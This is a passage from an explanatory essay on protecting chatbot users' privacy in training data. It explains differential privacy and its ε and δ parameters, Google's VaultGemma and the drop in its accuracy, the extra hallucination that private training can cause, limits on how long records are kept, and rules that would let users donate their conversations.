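Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Its aim is that a computation should give nearly the same result whether or not any one record was in the data, so that nobody can learn much about that record from the result. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record, and let M be a computation that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

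Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning, but it holds for every record from the start, so nobody has to ask the developer to remove anything.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of anything a model does, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε = 1 and we ignore δ, training on the driver's message can raise the probability of a given behavior from 1% to at most 2.72%, since e¹ is about 2.72. If her employer starts out thinking there is an even chance that her message was in the training data, he cannot become more than 73% sure that it was (2.72 divided by 3.72), however closely he studies the model. With ε = 10 he could become 99.995% sure, so the guarantee would give almost no protection.

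The number δ allows for a small chance that the protection fails. It has to be tiny, because a program that published one record chosen at random from a million would satisfy the definition with δ equal to one in a million, although it would expose somebody completely. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the usual δ as much smaller than one divided by the number of people. The paper also notes that privacy losses accumulate when several analyses use the same data. If OpenAI trained six models in turn on the driver's conversation, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee could be as weak as ε = 6, which allows a factor of about 400.

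To train a model this way, a program calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a large batch, adds random noise, and adjusts the weights. The cap limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

This protection depends on what counts as one record. Suppose the developer protects each conversation with ε = 1, and the driver mentions her seizure in ten of them. Her guarantee as a person weakens to ε = 10, the nearly worthless figure above. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial data from private records, gives the example of a user who repeats a bank account number in several messages. The model can memorise the number even though the training protected each message separately. The guide recommends that one record cover at least all of a user's data whenever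 possible.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes two ways to provide the stronger form of differential privacy, which protects all of a person's records together. A developer can cap the number of records each person contributes, or limit the combined change that all of a person's records make to the model's weights. Either way, the developer must know which conversations came from the same person. OpenAI removes that link before training, so its de-identification would interfere with this form of differential privacy unless the company kept a random code for each user.

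Protecting each user does not protect people whom several users discuss. If four drivers at the depot all write about the colleague's heart condition, the model could learn about it from their combined messages. The guide mentions a stricter version that treats a text as belonging to more than one person, but a developer would need to work out who those people are. Differential privacy also cannot help with a chatbot's memory. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* points out that removing the only user of a personal assistant would remove what it is supposed to adapt to.

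### VaultGemma and the price of the guarantee

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The model is small, with one billion weights, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 2, an observer who was initially 50% sure that a given record was in the data could become at most 88% sure.

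The guarantee applies to each record, here a sequence of 1,024 tokens (about two or three pages of text), and not to each person. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counts repeated sequences separately. For a sequence that occurred seven times, the guarantee could weaken to ε = 14, which allows a factor of more than a million.

These are worst cases, and the model did much better when Google tested it. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. The test detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every ordinary Gemma model Google tested had memorised some passages. A failed attempt at extraction proves little on its own, but the mathematics also limits what a better attempt could find.

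The privacy protection made VaultGemma considerably less capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39% and the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from the privacy protection.

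More recent work suggests that such scores do not capture all the drawbacks of differentially private training. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles from a title and checked each factual claim against the real article. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were right, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better on these topics than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen the articles. VaultGemma filled gaps in what it had learned with false statements instead of simply leaving that information out.

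Ramesh and colleagues also tried to teach an older model invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. The method should keep a model from learning about the driver's seizure, but the same effect makes it a poor way to teach a model the dose of a rare drug.

Differential privacy gives better results for the use that matters to chatbot users, which is training on their conversations. A developer could train a model normally on public text and use differential privacy only when it adjusts the model on conversations. It wants general lessons from chats, such as which explanations people find clear, and it can learn the same lesson from thousands of conversations. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, adjusting an existing model in this way reduced accuracy by between 2.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with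 gaps of 8.7 and 10.9 points between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 on the same topics. The adjustment did not noticeably damage what the model already knew, but the guarantees were looser than VaultGemma's, with ε at 8 or 16. The tests also used encyclopaedia articles and older models, so the figures may not hold for a current chatbot.

Differential privacy protects users only from what the trained model might reveal about them. It does not protect the log or the stored training set, where OpenAI's agents apparently found users' pictures. It also does not address the objection of a user who does not want their conversations used at all, however little the model retains.

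### What stronger rules would cost

A developer that keeps no records cannot later check what happened. After an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, the victims' families would have no log to rely on, and without its records, OpenAI would probably not have found the images its agents leaked. A rule that abolished records would therefore protect companies and users from each other.

Much of the safety work does not require keeping everyone's conversations for long, though. Software can check each message as it arrives, inside a protected chip if necessary, and the company can keep only the flagged messages, for a fixed period. Anthropic has reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam, a pattern no single conversation would have revealed. The company would lose the ability to search a year of old conversations for a newly discovered kind of misuse. A retention limit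 of perhaps 30 or 60 days would preserve some of that ability, with much less risk to people who did nothing wrong.

Developers would also learn less from real use. Paid testers do not write the way frightened people do, and the loss may be greatest for speakers of languages with little text on the internet. But a developer that relies on this argument should publish evidence for it, for instance by comparing versions of a model trained with and without users' chats.

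Some users want to share their conversations. A woman with a rare form of epilepsy who has had years of bad advice may be glad if her conversations improve the advice others get. A flat ban on training with health data would stop her for her own protection, which is hard to defend if she understands the risk. This objection has less force against a law that makes companies owe every user duties of security and loyalty, because hardly anyone would choose to have their conversations stored carelessly or used to manipulate them.

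The law could forbid companies to train on sensitive conversations unless users donate them. The rules for donation would matter, because a company allowed to ask for donations could ask every week until the user gives in. It would be better to let users donate one conversation at a time, after they have finished it and can reread it. The driver would then see the sentence about her colleague before donating the conversation, and the company could require her to remove it.
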